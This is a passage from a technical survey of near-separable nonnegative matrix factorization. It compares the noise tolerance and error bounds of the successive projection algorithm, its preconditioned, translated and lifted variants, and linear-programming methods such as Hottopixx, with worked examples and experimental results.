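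For r = 2, the error is of order 𝒦(W)ε at both steps. After the first projection, one basis vector is still long and only a short residual of the other remains. Mixing the two shortens a column roughly in proportion to the weight on the residual, so noise can shift only a little weight. If ε is at most σ₂(W)/(271𝒦(W)), both errors are at most 18𝒦(W)ε. With K(W) = 1 and σ₂(W) = 0.1, the noise can be up to about 0.0037%, and the errors are at most 180ε. This noise limit is about 12 times higher than in the general theorem, and the error bound is about 44 times smaller.

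### Three basis vectors can produce the quadratic error

For r ≥ 3, Barbarino and Gillis proved that the square cannot be avoided. Their example, scaled so that K(W) = 1, has the basis vectors

w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0, ½, −t) and w₃ = (½, ½, t),

where t is small. SPA correctly selects w₁ first, because it is the longest, and the projection then removes the first coordinate. In the plane of the other two coordinates, w₂ and w₃ become (½, −t) and (½, t), the lower and upper ends of a short vertical segment. All mixtures of the two lie on this segment. Both ends lie on a circle around the origin, and because the segment is so short, the circle bulges only slightly beyond it. Every point on the segment is therefore almost as far from the origin as the ends.

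A little noise is now enough to create a tie. Barbarino and Gillis shorten the pure columns for w₂ and w₃ by ε and lengthen one mixture near w₂ by ε. They choose the mixture so that all three columns have the same residual norm, which means SPA may select the mixture instead of a pure column.

For t = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this mixture has 5.4% of its weight on w₃. In the plane, it is 0.011 from w₂. In the original data, w₂ and w₃ also differ by ½ in the first coordinate, so the mixture is 0.029 from w₂, or 29 times the noise. For t = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, the distance is still 0.026, or about 2,600 times the noise. 𝒦(W) rises from about 7.5 to 75 between the two cases, so conditioning that is 10 times worse makes the error about 90 times larger relative to the noise.

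The argument for the first step fails here because two distances now matter. Projection brings w₂ and w₃ close together, which makes them easy to confuse, but the harm from confusing them depends on their unchanged distance in the original data.

The error bound of Gillis and Vavasis is therefore tight for r ≥ 3, apart from constant factors. The example does not show that 80 is the best constant or that the limit on ε has to be so strict. Modified versions of SPA can still have a smaller error, and preconditioning the data reduces it to order 𝒦(W)ε. For plain SPA, Barbarino and Gillis conclude that the first extracted column is more reliable than the later ones.

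### Random noise

The bounds so far allow for noise designed to mislead SPA, whereas measurement errors are often closer to random. Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection*, study data in which every entry has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and the weights in each column sum to exactly one. The noise level ε is then the length of the longest of n random columns with m entries each. For large n, they show that it is close to

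- s√(2 ln n) if m is much smaller than ln n,
- s√m if m is much larger than ln n,
- s√(a₁ ln n) if m = a₀ ln n, where a₁ > 2 solves a₁ − a₀ ln a₁ = 2 + a₀ − a₀ ln a₀.

A hyperspectral image with 188 wavelengths and 47,750 pixels has a₀ ≈ 17.5. If the noise has standard deviation s per entry, a typical noise column has length 13.7s and the longest about 17s. If the image contains five orthonormal basis vectors, the Gillis–Vavasis theorem applies as long as 17s is below 0.0031, so s must be below about 0.00018.

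More pixels would make ε slightly larger, so collecting more data does not improve the guarantee. SPA returns individual data columns without averaging them, so each keeps its noise. It also favors columns that noise has lengthened. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 noisy points from a triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 4) and (5, 2) and noise of standard deviation 1. SPA's triangle extends well beyond the true one. Jiang and Ke (2025), in *Semi-supervised Vertex Hunting, with Applications in Network and Text Analysis*, note that the error of methods like SPA does not shrink as n grows. Their method improves with more data, but it needs points whose weights are known, at least up to an unknown rescaling.

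Without such knowledge, one can still reduce the noise before running SPA. When the weights sum to one, the exact data lie in a flat region of only r − 1 dimensions. Jin and colleagues fit such a region to the data and project every point onto it, which discards most of the noise. In the example image, the longest noise column shrinks from about 17s to about 5s. They then replace each point with the average of its neighbors and delete points with too few neighbors. If a fixed fraction of the points is pure for each basis vector and m is small enough relative to n, the noise term in their bound falls further, to the order of s√(ln ln n). In simulations with three basis vectors, projection and averaging each gave smaller errors than plain SPA, and the combination gave the smallest.

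### A disputed bound

Jin and colleagues turn these noise levels into errors using a new bound for plain SPA. It differs from the Gillis–Vavasis bound in how it measures noise and in using σ_{r−1}(W) instead of σ_r(W). Noise on a point deep inside the convex hull of the basis vectors does not affect SPA, so the new bound counts only how far data points lie outside the hull and how noisy the best pure column for each basis vector is. For the change of singular value, they argue that difficulty should depend on the shape of the hull and not on how close it is to the origin. Unlike σ_r(W), σ_{r−1}(W) is close to zero only if the hull is nearly flat.

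The new bound would be much tighter. In their example with the basis vectors (20, 20, 10), (20, 30, 10) and (30, 22, 10), the older formula gives an error bound of 2,151, which is useless because the vectors are no longer than 39, while the new formula gives 18.7.

However, Barbarino and Gillis found a counterexample to the use of σ_{r−1}(W). Let the basis vectors be (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let the data columns be (0, 1), (ε, 1) and (0, 0). The column (ε, 1) is a noisy copy of the first basis vector and slightly longer than (0, 1), so SPA selects it first. The projection leaves (0, 1) with a residual of length about ε and (0, 0) with none. SPA therefore selects (0, 1) next and misses the second basis vector by 1, however small ε is. Here K(W) and σ₁(W) both equal 1, so the new bound would limit the error to 31ε.

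SPA makes the same two selections if (0, 0.1) replaces (0, 0), so the zero vector is not the cause. In both cases W has rank 1, which is less than r, so the rank limit applies. Requiring σ_r(W) > 0 rules this out, while the weaker condition σ_{r−1}(W) > 0 still allows it.

The counterexample also affects the denoising method of Jin and colleagues, whose error bounds rely on the new theorem. As written, the method runs SPA on points with only r − 1 coordinates, so the residual is zero after r − 1 selections and the choice of the last column is arbitrary. Adding the same nonzero constant to every point as an extra coordinate restores the missing dimension. The results on the length of the noise do not depend on the disputed theorem and still hold when combined with the bound of Gillis and Vavasis, as in the image example.

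## Preconditioning, translation and lifting of the data

SPA's noise limit is so strict mainly because it shrinks with the square of 𝒦(W). But the user can change the conditioning of the basis vectors by transforming the data before running SPA. Multiplying near-separable data by a matrix Q gives

QX = (QW)H + QN.

The weights H stay the same, so the pure columns keep their positions, but the basis vectors are now the columns of QW. Preconditioning means choosing Q so that QW is better conditioned than W.

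When m = r, the ideal choice is W⁻¹, which turns the basis vectors into unit vectors. It magnifies the noise by a factor of up to 1/σ_r(W), but the better conditioning usually outweighs this. In the earlier example with r = 5, K(W) = 1 and σ₅(W) = 0.1, the theorem for plain SPA holds for noise up to 0.0003%. After the ideal transformation, the conditioning ratio is 1 and the noise is at most ten times larger, so the limit rises to 0.1 × 0.25/81, or about 0.03%. The error bound falls from 8,001ε to at most about 1,800ε.

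Since W is unknown, Q must be computed from the data. Any rotation of W⁻¹ works as well as W⁻¹ itself, because rotations preserve lengths and angles.

### The smallest ellipsoid around the data

The method in *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* estimates Q from the shape of the data cloud:

1. Compute the truncated SVD of X and replace each data column by its r coordinates along the leading left singular vectors.
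2. Find the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains all these columns. An ellipsoid is the set of points x with xᵀAx ≤ 1, and its volume is proportional to det(A)^(−1/2). The task is therefore to maximize det(A) subject to xᵀAx ≤ 1 for every column x. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over symmetric matrices, can do this.
3. Factor A as QᵀQ. Multiplying by Q turns the ellipsoid into the unit ball.
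4. Run SPA on the transformed columns, and return the columns of the original X at the positions it selects.

On exact data the best A is (WWᵀ)⁻¹, so Q equals W⁻¹ up to a rotation. To prove this, we can change coordinates so that the basis vectors become the unit vectors, which scales all volumes by the same factor. If an ellipsoid contains the unit vectors, the diagonal entries of its matrix are at most 1. The determinant is at most the product of these entries, so the best matrix is the identity, which gives the unit ball. The ball also contains every mixture, because nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1 have squares that sum to at most 1.

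Small noise distorts this ball only a little. If ε is at most σ_r(W)/(8r√r), the eigenvalues of the ellipsoid's matrix in the new coordinates have a product of at least 0.84 and a sum of at most r + 1. From these bounds, Gillis and Vavasis show that every eigenvalue lies between 1/10 and 4. The condition number of QW is therefore at most √40, or about 6.3, however badly conditioned W is. Preconditioned SPA therefore tolerates noise of order σ_r(W)/(r√r), with an error of order ε𝒦(W). This noise limit is higher than that of plain SPA by a factor of order 𝒦(W)²/r. Since no guarantee can hold for noise beyond σ_r(W), the limit can be improved only in its dependence on r.

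Preconditioning gave a large gain in a version of the earlier midpoint test with 20 basis vectors in 20 dimensions, where the noise moved each midpoint outward by a fraction t of its distance from the average of the basis vectors. Plain SPA found every pure column only up to t = 0.01, and the preconditioned version did so up to t = 0.45. The preconditioned version tolerated this much noise because the pure columns alone determine the ellipsoid until the midpoints reach the surface of the unit ball in the transformed coordinates. A midpoint has length 0.71 in these coordinates without noise, and reaches the surface at t ≈ 0.453.

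Computing the ellipsoid took 2.8 seconds in this test, compared with 0.003 seconds for plain SPA. At most r(r+1)/2 columns are needed to determine the ellipsoid, so for large images Gillis and Vavasis fit it to a few columns chosen by SPA, add the columns that lie furthest outside it, drop those strictly inside, and repeat. The ellipsoid also doesn't need to be computed to high precision. Gillis and Ma (2014), in *Enhancing Pure-Pixel Identification Performance via Preconditioning*, proved that an ellipsoid whose determinant is only half the optimum raises the error bound by a factor of less than three. For r ≥ 3, this approximation leaves the order of the noise limit unchanged.

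### Selecting the points on the ellipsoid

Two weeks before Gillis and Vavasis, Mizutani (2013) published *Ellipsoidal Rounding for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability*, whose method uses the same ellipsoid without preconditioning. It returns the data columns that lie on the ellipsoid's surface. When the data are exact, these are the pure columns.

With noise N, it still returns exactly the pure columns if the spectral norm of N (its largest singular value) is below σ_r(W)(1 − μ)/4, where μ is the largest Euclidean norm among the other columns' weight vectors. A column with 99% of its weight on one basis vector and 1% on another has μ ≈ 0.99, which lowers the limit to about 0.0025σ_r(W). A second pure column for the same basis vector lowers it to zero. Gillis and Vavasis consider it unreasonable to assume that such near-duplicates are absent in practice.

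When the noise exceeds the limit, the ellipsoid may touch more than r points. Mizutani then uses the ellipsoid as a filter and chooses r of these points with SPA or another greedy method. This resembles preconditioned SPA, in which all the columns on the ellipsoid have length 1 after the transformation and tie for the first selection.

The guarantee of Gillis and Vavasis assumes m = r, but an image has many more wavelengths (m) than materials (r). *Robustness Analysis of Preconditioned Successive Projection Algorithm for General Form of Separable NMF Problem* (Mizutani, 2015) removes this assumption by including the SVD step in the analysis. If the spectral norm ‖N‖₂ is at most σ_r(W)/(1225√r), the error is at most (432κ(W) + 4)‖N‖₂, where κ(W) is the condition number of W.

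This condition is hard to meet when there are many columns, because the spectral norm of N can be up to √n times the noise level ε. In the earlier example of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the longest noise column has length 17s, but the spectral norm of N is about (√188 + √47,750)s, or 232s. For five orthonormal basis vectors, Mizutani's condition requires s to be below about 0.0000016, while the theorem for plain SPA allows 0.00018. The guarantee for preconditioned SPA allows more noise than the guarantee for plain SPA only if 𝒦(W) exceeds about 11.

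### Cheaper transformations

Pre-whitening, a standard step in signal processing, rescales the r coordinates from the SVD so that each has the same sum of squares over all the data, which avoids computing the ellipsoid. In the test with 20 basis vectors, it was exactly as robust as the ellipsoid and took 0.024 seconds. But how well it works depends on how the mixtures are distributed. If they are spread evenly over all possible proportions and the noise is small, Gillis and Ma's bound on the condition number of QW is about √(1 + r), or 2.4 for five basis vectors. If almost every column contains the same single basis vector, the condition number can reach √(n − r + 1), which is 218 for an image of 47,750 pixels. An image of a large field of grass with a small patch of road is therefore a bad case for pre-whitening, but not for the ellipsoid.

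SPA can also be used to compute its own preconditioner. The first run selects r columns, the left inverse of these columns serves as Q, and a second run on QX makes the final selection. Gillis and Ma interpret this as fitting the smallest ellipsoid to only the r selected columns. The procedure takes about twice as long as a single run of SPA.

The noise condition is the same as for plain SPA, because the first run has to succeed. Under that condition, the r selected columns are close enough to W that the condition number of QW is below 3.6 when m = r. The second run then has an error of order ε𝒦(W) instead of ε𝒦(W)².

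Barbarino and Gillis proved that neither the ellipsoid nor self-preconditioning can do better than order ε𝒦(W). Their example has the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, δ), so 𝒦(W) = 1/δ. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the data columns are

(1, 0), (0, 0.099) and (0.02, 0.099).

The third column is a mixture with 2% of its weight on the first basis vector, and noise has lengthened it slightly. Lowering its second coordinate slightly ensures that plain SPA selects the first two columns, both within 0.001 of a basis vector. Preconditioning with these two columns turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third into approximately (0.02, 1). The third is now the longest, so the second run selects it in place of the second column. In the original data, its distance from (0, 0.1) is 0.02, or 2ε𝒦(W). The ellipsoid method can fail in the same way, because the smallest ellipsoid has to touch all three columns.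 Although preconditioning improves the worst case, it makes the result on these data 20 times worse.

### Translation

If each column of H sums to exactly one, subtracting the same vector v from every data column also preserves H, because it subtracts v from every basis vector. Arora and colleagues used this translation in a 2013 algorithm for topic models. Translated SPA selects the longest column, as usual, but then subtracts it from all the data instead of projecting it out. Later rounds use the ordinary projection.

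The subtraction moves one basis vector to the origin without using up a dimension, so translated SPA can find up to rank(W) + 1 basis vectors. For the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plain SPA stops after finding two corners. Translated SPA first selects (−1, −1) and subtracts it, which moves the other corners to (2, 1) and (1, 2). It then finds both in two projection rounds. Data with more than rank(W) + 1 basis vectors require a method such as SNPA.

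Translation can also improve the conditioning when W has full rank. Raising the same triangle to a small height δ gives the earlier example in which 𝒦(W) is of order 1/δ. Subtracting the first corner leaves (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Both have norm √5, and the smallest singular value of the matrix they form is 1, so the ratio falls to √5 for every δ. Translation at most doubles 𝒦(W). It also delays the quadratic error by one step. Barbarino and Gillis proved that the first two selections have errors of order ε𝒦(W), as do all three when r = 3.

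After selecting r columns, the 2013 algorithm, Fast Anchor Words, refines them one at a time by projecting out the other r − 1 and replacing the column with whichever data column is then longest. This lowers the error bound to order ε𝒦(W), but the noise limit still shrinks with 𝒦(W)², and the algorithm takes about r times as long as SPA.

### Centering and lifting

Subtracting a data column is convenient, but subtracting another vector may give better conditioning. Barbarino and Gillis subtract the average of the data from every column and then append a row whose entries all equal a constant c. The extra row lifts the data away from the origin, restoring the dimension that centering removes. Adding this row also preserves H, again provided that the weights sum to one.

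If the subtracted vector is the average of the basis vectors, the lifted basis has the r − 1 nonzero singular values of the centered basis plus one new value, c√r. The condition number is smallest when c√r lies between the smallest and largest of the others. In the triangle example, the centered corners are (−1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with nonzero singular values √3 and 1. Any c between 0.58 and 1 is therefore suitable, and c = 0.58 gives a conditioning ratio of about 1.5. The original triangle was badly conditioned because its lift, the height δ, was far too small.

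In practice, the average and the range for c have to come from the data. The average of the data can be far from the average of the basis vectors if one ingredient dominates. Barbarino and Gillis have no noise guarantee for their choices. The exact value of c mattered little in their tests, although a value ten times larger clearly worsened the conditioning.

### Comparing the variants

Barbarino and Gillis compared these methods on 6,120 random matrices with 10 basis vectors each. Half the matrices contained random mixtures of the basis vectors, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a common model for proportions), plus Gaussian noise. The noise level was the total norm of the noise divided by that of the exact data. The other half contained the midpoints of all pairs of basis vectors, pushed outward by a fraction t as before. The table gives the highest noise level at which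 each method found every pure column in all 30 matrices tested at that level.

| Method | Random mixtures, well-conditioned W | Random mixtures, condition number 10⁶ | Midpoints, well-conditioned W | Midpoints, 10 basis vectors in 9 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000050 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Translated SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| Fast Anchor Words | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.263 | 0.100 |
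| Centered and lifted SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| Self-preconditioned SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.380 | 0 |
| Centered, lifted and self-preconditioned SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.417 | 0.302 |

For well-conditioned W and random mixtures, plain SPA performs as well as the other methods. The methods perform differently on the midpoints because these points all lie on edges of the convex hull and the noise pushes them outward. Self-preconditioning doubles the tolerated noise in this case, while translation or lifting alone slightly lowers it. In nine dimensions, plain and self-preconditioned SPA necessarily miss one of the 10 basis vectors, and only the combination of all three steps tolerates substantial noise.

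Both approaches have limits on the badly conditioned matrices. Translation removes one very small singular value, but the next smallest is only about five times larger. At a noise level of 0.000001, translation reduces the average conditioning ratio from about 550,000 to 200,000, while self-preconditioning reduces it to 1.1. But at 0.0002, the first run of SPA is no longer reliable, and the ratio after self-preconditioning averages about 800. Centering and lifting the data first lowers this to about 120.

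Barbarino and Gillis left out the ellipsoid method because earlier tests had found it similar to self-preconditioning, which is much faster. They left a comparison on real data to future work. Gillis and Ma's preliminary tests on real hyperspectral images showed no clear gain from preconditioning.

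## Linear programs and other self-dictionary methods

SPA recognizes pure columns by their length. Other methods test directly whether a column is a mixture of other columns. They can do this with linear programming, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The methods below assume that the entries of each noiseless data column and each basis vector sum to one, as do the weights in each mixture. In this section, ε and all distances are measured by sums of absolute values, not Euclidean norms.

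### Testing one column at a time

Arora and colleagues developed the first polynomial-time algorithm for separable data. It solves one linear program per column to test whether that column lies in the convex hull of the others. On exact data, a mixture lies in this hull because the other columns include the pure ones, while a pure column lies outside it, ignoring duplicates. The columns that lie outside therefore form W.

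With noise, a nearly pure neighbor can reproduce a pure column almost perfectly, so the algorithm must ignore close neighbors as well as duplicates. How close depends on α, the smallest distance from any basis vector to the convex hull of the others. For three unit vectors, α is 2. For the thin triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), it is 0.02. Bittorf, Recht and colleagues (2012), in *Factoring nonnegative matrices with linear programs*, summarize the algorithm, which amounts to three steps:

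1. For each column, set aside all columns closer to it than 5ε/α + 2ε.
2. Compute its distance to the convex hull of the remaining columns, and keep it if this distance exceeds 2ε.
3. Group kept columns that are within 10ε/α + 6ε of each other, and take one column from each group.

A mixture far from every pure column does not pass step 2, because noise can move it at most 2ε away from the hull of the pure columns. Every kept column is therefore within 5ε/α + 2ε of a pure column, and within 5ε/α + 3ε of a basis vector. Two kept columns near the same basis vector are at most 10ε/α + 6ε apart, so they fall in the same group. Basis vectors are at least α apart, so kept columns near different ones are at least α − (10ε/α + 6ε) apart. The algorithm's noise limit, ε < α²/(20 + 13α), ensures that this gap is larger than the grouping distance, so the groups stay separate.

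The published error bound is 10ε/α + 6ε. For α = 1, the noise can be up to 3% and the error is at most 16ε. For α = 0.1, the noise limit falls to 0.047% and the error bound rises to 106ε. *Robustness Analysis of Hottopixx, a Linear Programming Model for Factoring Nonnegative Matrices* (Gillis, 2012) shows that no algorithm can achieve an error of smaller order than ε/α, or guarantee anything once ε reaches α/2.

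The algorithm is difficult to use in practice because it needs α as an input, and α depends on the basis vectors the algorithm is supposed to find. It also computes the distance between every pair of columns and solves n linear programs.

### The data as their own dictionary

A self-dictionary method replaces the n tests with a single problem. If the pure columns come first and there is no noise, then X = [W, WH′]. This equals XC, where the first r rows of the n-by-n matrix C are [I_r, H′] and the other rows are zero. The entry C_ij is the weight of column i in the reconstruction of column j, so if row i is zero, the reconstruction doesn't use column i. Finding W therefore means finding a nonnegative C with X ≈ XC and only r nonzero rows. Without the restriction on rows, C could be the identity matrix, which reconstructs X exactly but uses every column.

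Searching over all choices of r rows is too slow, so practical methods use a convex substitute for the number of nonzero rows. One is the sum of each row's largest entry. Once a row contains a weight of 1, other weights up to 1 in that row don't increase the sum, so minimizing it favors solutions in which all the columns use the same few rows.

Bittorf and colleagues mention two earlier methods of this kind, by Esser and colleagues and by Elhamifar and colleagues, which penalize C for having many nonzero rows. Both have trouble with duplicates because two copies of a pure column can each take half the weight, which leaves the sum of row maxima unchanged even though C has an extra nonzero row. Elhamifar's guarantee covers only exact data without duplicate pure columns. Esser's covers noise only in the limit as it goes to zero, and requires removing near-duplicates first.

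### Hottopixx

Bittorf and colleagues turned the self-dictionary problem into a single linear program, which they called Hottopixx. Given r and ε, it minimizes

p₁C₁₁ + p₂C₂₂ + … + p_nC_nn

subject to

- ‖x_j − Xc_j‖₁ ≤ 2ε for every j, where x_j and c_j are the jth columns of X and C,
- C₁₁ + C₂₂ + … + C_nn = r,
- 0 ≤ C_ij ≤ C_ii ≤ 1 for all i and j.

The objective coefficients p₁, …, p_n can be any distinct numbers. Hottopixx then selects the r columns of X with the largest diagonal entries in C.

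The diagonal entries of C show how strongly each column is selected. They sum to r, and none can exceed 1. Because C_ij ≤ C_ii, no reconstruction can use column i with a weight above C_ii, and if C_ii is zero, so is the rest of row i. The same constraint makes C_ii the largest entry in its row, so the trace equals the sum of the row maxima. The first constraint allows a reconstruction error of up to 2ε because, even with the ideal C, both the column itself and the pure columns that reconstruct it contain noise of up to ε. The objective coefficients determine which of several duplicate columns is selected.

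If the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with r = 2 and ε = 0, the linear program has only one feasible solution. The first column cannot be written using either of the others, because both have a positive second coordinate, so C₁₁ = 1. Likewise, C₂₂ = 1. The diagonal entries of C must sum to r, so C₃₃ = 0 and the third column of C is (½, ½, 0). This solution identifies the two pure columns whatever the objective coefficients are.

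Now suppose the user sets ε to 0.2, although the data are still exact. Each column may then have an error of 0.4, so C₁₁ and C₂₂ can fall to 0.6. If the costs are 1, 2 and −1, the program assigns the remaining 0.8 to C₃₃, and Hottopixx selects the third column, which is the mixture. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (Gillis and Luce, 2013) analyzes this example for r unit vectors and their average. With unfavorable costs, Hottopixx fails once ε exceeds 1/(2(r + 1)), even though the basis vectors are as far apart as possible.

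The noise guarantee has the same dependence on r. Let κ stand for κ(W), the conic-hull distance defined earlier, which is between α/2 and α here. Let β be the largest single weight in any column other than the r pure ones. If a pure column receives less than a full vote, other columns must supply the rest of its reconstruction. They contain at most a fraction β of the right basis vector, and each missing unit of that vector adds at least κ to the error. Gillis concludes that a pure column's vote is at least

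1 − 9ε/(κ(1 − β)).

If ε is at most κ(1 − β)/(9(r + 1)), every pure column has more than r/(r + 1) of a vote. All other columns together then have less than that, so Hottopixx selects exactly the pure columns, and the only error is the noise in those columns. Bittorf and colleagues had proved a similar result with a stricter limit on ε.

### Duplicate pure columns

A second pure column for the same basis vector makes β equal to 1 and lowers the noise limit to zero. *Refinement of Hottopixx Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability* (Mizutani, 2022) gives an example with three copies of (1, 0) and two copies of (0, 1). If each copy of (1, 0) receives a third of a vote and each copy of (0, 1) receives half a vote, the fit is perfect and the votes add up to 2. But the two largest votes both belong to copies of (0, 1), so the selection misses (1, 0).

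With exact data, Hottopixx avoids this split because moving all the votes to the copy with the smallest objective coefficient lowers the objective. With noise, the copies are no longer identical, and splitting the vote can be the only way to meet the required fit without using a column with a large coefficient. Gillis constructed data in which r − 1 near-copies of one basis vector each receive 1/(r − 1) of a vote. A mixture of the other basis vectors receives more, so Hottopixx selects it instead. This can happen as soon as the noise exceeds κ/(r − 1)².

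Gillis's remedy is a postprocessing step that adds up the votes within a radius of 2ε around each column. It selects the column with the largest total, provided that this total exceeds r/(r + 1), removes the votes in that total, and repeats. If it finds fewer than r columns, it doubles the radius and starts again. In the five-column example, the copies of each basis vector have one vote in total, which is more than the required 2/3, so the postprocessing selects one copy of each.

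This works because the votes within a distance of roughly 16(r + 1)ε/κ of any basis vector add up to more than r/(r + 1). Let ω be the smallest distance between two basis vectors. If ε is below κω/(99(r + 1)), the error is at most 49(r + 1)ε/κ + 2ε, with no restriction on duplicates.

Gillis tested the postprocessing on data built to mislead Hottopixx, with 40 basis vectors that each appeared three times. At a noise level of 0.046, Hottopixx alone found 35% of the basis vectors, and postprocessing raised this to 95%. The postprocessing took about 5% of the time needed to solve the linear program.

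### Programs that need fewer inputs

Hottopixx needs both r and ε. Gillis and Luce removed the need for r by dropping the trace constraint and requiring all objective coefficients to be positive. Every unnecessary vote then raises the objective, so the program has no leftover votes to distribute. In the three-column example with ε = 0.2, the votes become 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The number of votes above ½ gives r.

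They also found that a tolerance of ε works better than 2ε. With this choice, and again assuming no duplicates, the noise limit is κ(1 − β)/15, which does not depend on r. With postprocessing, Gillis and Luce could prove only the same limit as for Hottopixx, although they expected the dependence on r could be removed.

Gillis and Luce's linear program also works without normalizing the columns. In a collection of raw word counts, a document may be ten times as long as the only pure document on its topic, and its reconstruction then needs a weight of 10. Gillis and Luce allow weights above 1 by replacing C_ij ≤ C_ii with ‖x_i‖₁C_ij ≤ ‖x_j‖₁C_ii. They also limit the absolute error of each column. Normalization would limit the relative error instead, so the program would have to fit a nearly empty document very closely even if its few words were mostly noise.

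Mizutani's version removes the other input, ε. It keeps the r votes but minimizes the largest column error instead of a cost. The ideal C has an error of at most 2ε, so the optimal C does too, and Gillis's argument applies without change. The noise limit without duplicates is therefore still κ(1 − β)/(9(r + 1)). No costs break ties between exact duplicates, so the user must delete them first or apply postprocessing. With postprocessing, the noise limit is κω/(578(r + 1)), about six times stricter than Gillis's, and the error is at most 136(r + 1)ε/κ.

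### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, the hull test is the algorithm of Arora and colleagues, and the fourth row is the program of Gillis and Luce. The limits for that program and for plain Hottopixx apply when no pure column has a duplicate. The SPA row uses Euclidean norms.

| Method | Noise limit | Error bound | Operations | Inputs besides X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull test | α²/(20 + 13α) | (10/α + 6)ε | order mn² for the distances, plus n linear programs | α, ε |
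| Hottopixx | κ(1 − β)/(9(r + 1)) | ε | at least order mn² | r, ε |
| Hottopixx with postprocessing | κω/(99(r + 1)) | (49(r + 1)/κ + 2)ε | at least order mn² | r, ε |
| Program without the trace constraint | κ(1 − β)/15 | ε | at least order mn² | ε |
| SPA | σ_r(W) · min(1/(2√(r−1)), 1/4)/(1 + 80𝒦(W)²) | (1 + 80𝒦(W)²)ε | about 2mnr | r |

For five orthonormal vectors, the noise limit is 8.7% for the hull test, 0.34% for Hottopixx with postprocessing and 0.31% for SPA. The differences are much larger for badly conditioned data such as the thin triangle, which has κ = 0.01, ω = 1.01 and 𝒦(W) ≈ 120. There, the hull test allows noise of about 0.00002 and Hottopixx with postprocessing about 0.000026, while the theorem for SPA allows less than 0.000000002. The two ways of measuring noise differ by a factor of at most √3 when there are only three rows, which is too little to explain this gap.

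The linear programs also work when W does not have full rank. The four images of Pan and Doshi-Velez, from which SPA can extract only three columns, have α = 1 after normalization. The hull test is therefore guaranteed to find all four if the noise is below 3%.

### Experiments

Bittorf and colleagues compared Hottopixx with the hull test in more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, using a fast approximate solver for Hottopixx. Hottopixx was at least 100 times faster and reconstructed the noisy data better, even though they gave only the hull test the true values of α and ε.

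SPA was a stronger competitor. Gillis and Luce generated 50-by-100 matrices with 10 basis vectors and either random mixtures with Gaussian noise or midpoints pushed outward, as in the earlier tests of SPA. In some tests, only one randomly chosen entry in each column had noise. They generated 25 matrices per noise level and gave the linear programs the true ε, which SPA does not use. The table shows the highest noise level at which each method found at least 99% of the pure columns on average. The running times also cover tests in which about a quarter of the noise entries were nonzero.

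| Method | Random mixtures, dense noise | Random mixtures, one noisy entry per column | Midpoints, dense noise | Midpoints, one noisy entry per column | Seconds per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottopixx | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 2.5–4.4 |
| SPA | 0.220 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.032 | under 0.1 |
| Gillis–Luce program, tolerance 2ε | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 10.5–56.9 |
| Gillis–Luce program, tolerance ε | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.083 | 0.178 | 20.5–88.1 |

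SPA tolerated two to sixteen times as much noise as Hottopixx and was more than 25 times faster. Gillis and Luce's program was the most robust in all four cases, but its advantage over SPA was small with dense noise and clear only with noise in a single entry. At noise levels beyond those in the table, it did slightly worse than SPA on random mixtures with dense noise. For the same sum of absolute values, noise in a single entry has a much larger Euclidean norm than noise spread over 50 entries, so it lengthens columns more and is more likely to make SPA select the wrong ones.

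The stick-figure drawings of Donoho and Stodden show how rank affects these methods. Gillis and Luce treated pixels as columns, so the basis vectors are the 16 limb positions. These span only 13 dimensions, so SPA stops after 13 selections. Their linear program found all 16 for any ε up to about 60, which is close to the sum of each basis vector's entries, 64. Hottopixx succeeded with ε = 0 but failed in most runs once ε exceeded about 0.03, although the drawings contain no noise.

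### Larger data sets

SPA remains widely used mainly because it needs far less computation than the linear programs. Their matrix C has n² entries, or 8.9 billion for the 94,249-pixel aerial image of an urban area. Gillis and Luce needed about a minute for a 100-by-100 matrix with a standard solver on a two-core machine. Users of their program also have to estimate ε, whereas SPA needs only r. The linear programs have better worst-case bounds, but SPA usually tolerates far more noise than its bound suggests, and preconditioning makes it more robust with little extra computation. The linear programs are most useful when n is small and either the basis vectors outnumber the rank of W or the noise is concentrated in a few entries.

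Several solvers are designed to raise the limit on n. Bittorf and colleagues solve Hottopixx approximately by incremental gradient descent, which updates C using one randomly chosen row of X at a time. On a 12-core machine, their program took 430 seconds to select 100 of 47,153 words from a collection of 781,265 news documents. A classifier that used 1,500 selected words had an error rate of 7%, compared with 5.5% when it used all the words. The noise guarantees assume an exact solution, but this solver makes only a limited number of passes over the data. It also still stores all of C.

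For models that add a row penalty to the squared error, the Frank–Wolfe method can avoid storing an n-by-n matrix. Suppose each column of C must be nonnegative and sum to one. Each step minimizes a linear approximation of the objective over all such matrices. The minimum lies at a corner, which is a matrix with a single nonzero entry in each column, and the method moves C part of the way toward it. If C starts at a corner, then after t steps each column has at most t + 1 nonzero entries, so C needs storage of order tn instead of n². The method requires a smooth penalty, so a smooth approximation has to replace the row maxima.

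Mizutani had also developed a solver that starts with a small part of the linear program and adds rows and columns as needed, but it still took 8 hours on the urban image. *Hyperspectral Image Data Reduction for Endmember Extraction* (Mizutani, 2025, revised May 2026) therefore shrinks the data first. The method represents each pixel by its r coordinates from the truncated SVD, then deletes every pixel that is a nonnegative combination of the remaining ones, which leaves 483 of the 94,249 pixels.

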